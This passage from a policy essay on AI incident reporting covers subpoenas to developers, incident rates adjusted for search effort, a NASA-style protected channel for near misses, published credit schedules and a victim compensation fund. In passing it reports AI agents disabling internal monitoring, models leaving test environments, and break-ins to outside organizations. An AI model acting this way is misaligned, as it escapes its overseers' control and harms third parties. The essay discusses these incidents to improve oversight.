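In 2026 the agency seems to have started more narrowly. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that a senior official called its investigation of AI developers industry-wide. But CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the subpoenas a spokesperson confirmed two weeks later went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if other developers receive the same questions later, the order matters because companies deciding in October whether to publish an incident could see whom the agency had asked first.

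Asking every developer the same questions reduces the disadvantage of disclosing first, because competitors have to search and answer too. It also makes silence riskier, because a developer that has found a break-in must admit it or have someone swear to a false answer, which can be a crime. The risk of prosecution matters to managers who might otherwise stay silent and expect to be gone by the time the company has to pay a fine.

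An answer of "none found" means little unless the developer also states how much it searched, because a check of only a sample could easily miss failures as rare as those in Anthropic's July review.

Companies can also answer evasively. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, describes carmakers that responded to vague federal requests by denying defects or using confusing language. One later recalled its cars over the same problem. Precise wording can help. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies didn't report thefts in which the encryption key had also been stolen. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

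Asking all developers the same questions after each disclosure has another weakness. Developers might press one another to keep quiet if every disclosure meant a new search for all of them. An authority could reduce that pressure by also asking a standard set of questions every year, which would require developers to keep their transcripts from one year to the next.

### Rates instead of counts

The answers would be more useful as rates. Suppose two developers report their incidents for the same year. Developer A searches every test run with software that catches 90 percent of incidents. Developer B searches a random tenth of its runs with software that catches half.

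| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test runs | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Runs searched | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Incidents found | 36 | 2 |
| Incidents found per 100,000 runs | 3.6 | 1 |
| Estimated incidents, including those missed | 40 | 40 |
| Estimated incidents per 100,000 runs | 4 | 20 |

A looks 18 times as dangerous as B by raw count, and it still looks worse, though by less, after dividing by the number of runs. But after adjusting for how hard each developer searched, B's rate is about five times A's.

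The estimate for B is very uncertain because it rests on two incidents. At a 95 percent confidence level, B's true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 72 incidents per 100,000 runs, while A's is probably between 3 and 6. An authority could give developers a reason to search more of their runs by judging each developer on the top of its range. If B searched all 200,000 runs and found 20 incidents, its range would narrow to about 6 to 15 per 100,000. Its score would improve from 72 to 15, even though it had disclosed 18 more incidents.

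Someone has to measure how many incidents each search misses. An auditor could add transcripts of known incidents to a developer's files and see how many the software flags. Researchers can also estimate how many reports are missing without such a test, as they have in aviation. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's databases.

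Incidents per hour of agent use may be a better measure than incidents per test run, because a run can last a minute or several days. Aviation authorities similarly publish accidents per 100,000 flight hours. A developer could also lower its rate per run by adding many short, harmless runs. Counting only runs in which a model could have reached the internet, as Anthropic did in July, makes this harder. An authority would still have to report severe incidents separately, because a stolen database shouldn't count the same as a rejected password.

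The published totals don't yet allow this adjustment. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, OpenAI said on September 30 that it had sent incident notices to 100 third parties, but the total came without the number of runs that produced it. It also included cases in which a model might have made an online service less available, so it can't be compared with the count of three organizations in Anthropic's July report.

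### A protected channel for near misses

Near misses are useful to engineers because they are common. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 percent did major harm. But a company that reports a near miss may be giving its regulator evidence for a fine. Wei and Heim find that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

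American aviation has had such a separation since 1975. Pilots, mechanics and others send reports to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms. NASA removes the names and returns a dated strip to the sender as proof of filing. The FAA promises not to seek the report or use it in an enforcement action, with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

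If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine a person who meets its conditions or suspend their license. The person must have filed a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows incompetence. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

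Filing leaves *p* unchanged, because NASA won't tell the FAA who filed, and cuts *R* to almost nothing. Penalties alone therefore give a qualifying pilot no reason to stay silent. Trust also depends on who reads the reports, and NASA employs active and retired pilots, along with retired controllers and mechanics, to read them. The system had received more than two million reports by 2023, according to Wei and Heim.

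The railroads' copy of this system did much worse, even though NASA ran it too. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA's independence was therefore not enough to make the system succeed. Wei and Heim attribute aviation's success partly to involving the industry early, and point out that labor unions help run other FAA reporting programs. AI companies have almost no unions and compete fiercely over technical secrets, so they may behave more like railroads.

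An AI version could cover a model that left its test environment but reached no outside system, or an agent that disabled internal monitoring without harming anyone. It would exclude break-ins, as the aviation version excludes accidents. The five-year limit would need to change, because a pilot may go many years without a violation, while a developer with 10 failures a year could lose its protection almost immediately. It would make more sense to deny protection for repeats of the same unrepaired fault.

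*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system designed for AI developers. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies the system would cover. Developers would send commercially sensitive details only to government, while other developers and outside experts would receive information about risks and how to reduce them. A developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to join even without a lower penalty.

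Kolt and colleagues propose removing names from some of the reports that competitors see, but they acknowledge that readers might guess the source from the test described. Readers often would, because there are so few frontier developers. Competitors could then leak the report or use it in sales pitches, so the developer that filed it could still suffer the reputational loss that discourages public disclosure.

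Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Suppose reporting a near miss costs a developer $500,000 in staff time and embarrassment, and a hidden one has a 5 percent chance of being discovered. Reporting would be worthwhile only if the developer stood to lose at least $10 million of its deposit. A deposit that size is trivial for the largest developers but could keep smaller ones from joining.

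The federal government is designing its own reporting process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of it. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. The institute isn't a regulator, so it could collect reports from developers as NASA does for aviation. But the chair of the FTC co-chairs the task force, as Curi notes. Unless the new process keeps reports from the FTC, developers would be reporting their near misses to a body co-led by the head of an agency that is investigating them.

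A reporting channel for companies also wouldn't protect their staff, whereas aviation's system accepts reports from anyone. Duball writes that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, and that one had been the company's contact for reviews of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Whatever happened, engineers at other companies may now hesitate to talk to evaluators. A neutral agency legally entitled to receive such information would give them a safer option.

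### Published reasons and shared decisions

A credit schedule is credible only if developers can see authorities following it. The FAA publishes ten factors it considers when setting a penalty, including whether a violation was deliberate and whether the violator should have foreseen the danger to others. An attorney general could publish a similar list, then explain each decision to sue or close a case in a page or two. Each explanation would cover how the office learned of the failure, what credit the company received and whether the office had questioned comparable developers. The SEC's explanation of why it took no action against Seaboard shows that an agency can do this without revealing everything in its files.

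Publishing the reasons for decisions helps developers predict R. Suppose a developer expects to lose $10 million by staying silent and thinks reporting is equally likely to cost $2 million or $30 million. Reporting would cost $16 million on average, so it stays silent. If earlier decisions showed that companies with good monitoring had paid $2 million, a developer with good monitoring would report. One with poor monitoring would learn that it faced $30 million and would still stay silent, so publishing reasons can't replace checks that raise *p*.

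Authorities have good reasons for some secrecy. Naming a company they decided not to sue could damage it unfairly, and a published account could help private plaintiffs. Officials might also protect themselves by filling these accounts with stock phrases that explain nothing. Delaying publication by six months would reduce the risk to active investigations, but removing the company's name would do little to protect it in such a small industry.

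Even a clear decision binds only the authority that made it. Alabama issued its own subpoena to OpenAI after signing the joint letter from 15 states, and on October 14 another group of states sued the company over chatbot safety, according to Curi. Suppose the federal government waives its penalty for a self-report, but 15 states each have an independent 10 percent chance of suing, and each suit would cost the developer $20 million. The developer still expects to pay $30 million and has a 79 percent chance of facing at least one suit.

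Authorities could agree that one of them will lead on each incident and that the others will honor any credit it gives or subtract penalties already paid. Since 2018, Justice Department policy has encouraged prosecutors to coordinate with other authorities so that a company doesn't pay repeatedly for the same misconduct. State attorneys general often investigate together, so they could make such an agreement without Congress. It would be fragile, because an attorney general elected on a promise to be tough on AI companies could withdraw or refuse to join. Only legislation could bind all the states or limit private suits.

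Sharing reports could make matters worse if the regulators who receive them don't also give developers credit for reporting. Arnold and Llerena want more sharing among states, federal agencies and allies, and note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows confidential exchanges with other countries. More sharing would help officials spot dangers early. But if a report to California could reach EU regulators, whose fines can be 3 percent of worldwide turnover, a developer would have to consider European penalties before telling California anything. An agreement to share reports should therefore limit how the recipient can use them.

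Coordination could also save developers work. Wei and Heim report that 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. For oil spills, railroad accidents and other emergencies, companies can call the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which alerts the right agencies, instead of contacting each one. A single office for AI incidents could do the same and record one date of disclosure, so that a developer wouldn't lose credit in one state for having reported to another first.

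### What would have changed in 2026

These rules might not have spared OpenAI a lawsuit. OpenAI admitted responsibility only after Hugging Face had gone public, so it could have earned only the smaller credit for late reports. If California proved that the company had removed safeguards and continued despite warnings, it might have earned none. The rules would have made a larger difference to the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted to the state. A published schedule would have given the company a reason to report them as it found them and to fear a penalty for hiding them.

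OpenAI could also have sent its October finding about agents disabling their monitoring through a protected channel. California couldn't then have used that report in its complaint, but it could still have demanded the underlying records. The public might have learned less. NASA reduces this problem in aviation by publishing its findings without names, and an AI agency could do the same.

Anthropic would have earned close to the full credit for the break-ins it found in July, since it told the affected organizations within days. The fourth break-in would have been a harder case, because Anthropic's first search had skipped the transcripts that showed it. A sensible schedule would preserve the credit if the search was reasonable and the company corrected the gap. Credit for the visa applications is less clear, because Anthropic took at least a week to tell the State Department about them.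 That would be too late under a 72-hour deadline but perhaps in time under a 15-day one. The word "immediately" in the White House order could mean either deadline.

Public reporting has too little detail about Meta's August disclosure to place it on a credit schedule. If the FTC had asked every developer the same questions, Meta would have had to say how many runs it had searched and what it had found, and Google and SpaceX would have had to answer too. If Meta had searched as thoroughly as Anthropic and found fewer incidents per run, the FTC would have had a good reason to treat it more leniently.

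### What the rules would cost

A fixed schedule limits officials' judgment, and companies will learn its thresholds and may plan around them. In Gujarat, officials who chose their own inspection targets did better than random selection, so eliminating discretion would waste what officials know. Letting them depart from the schedule if they publish their reasons would preserve much of that knowledge, but each exception would make the schedule harder for developers to rely on.

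Credit and protection will attract trivial reports. NASA has received two million aviation reports over 48 years, an average of more than 40,000 a year. It has the staff and routines to handle them, but a new AI office might not. The office could let developers combine minor incidents of the same type into one quarterly report, while requiring separate reports for any incident that reached an outside system. It would need clear definitions, because a vague threshold encourages developers to file too many unimportant reports and gives them an excuse to omit important ones.

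Wei and Heim warn that the close cooperation behind aviation's voluntary programs could lead to regulatory capture in AI, where officials start serving the companies they oversee. There are few experts, and they move between government and the companies. Among those who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone is biased, but an office that negotiates credit in private with former colleagues will struggle to convince outsiders that it is fair. Publishing the reasons for its decisions would be a partial safeguard, since a journalist or legislator could notice if one company kept getting better terms for similar conduct.

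The most serious harm could be to victims. Kolt and colleagues propose shielding participants in a reporting system from liability that arises from taking part. If lawmakers wrote that protection too broadly, a company might lose its right to sue over data stolen by an AI model because the developer had reported the theft. Credit for reporting should therefore reduce only the penalties owed to the state, and a developer should qualify only if it tells the people affected.

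A developer would still have a reason to hide a costly failure from a victim who hasn't noticed it, because reporting it would mean paying compensation. A common fund could weaken that reason. Developers would pay into it every year, and it would compensate victims whether or not the developer had reported the failure. The United States already has a fund for oil spills, financed partly by a tax on oil. To keep developers from becoming careless, an AI fund could base each developer's contribution on its adjusted rate of incidents, so that a company would pay more for failing often but not for admitting a particular failure.
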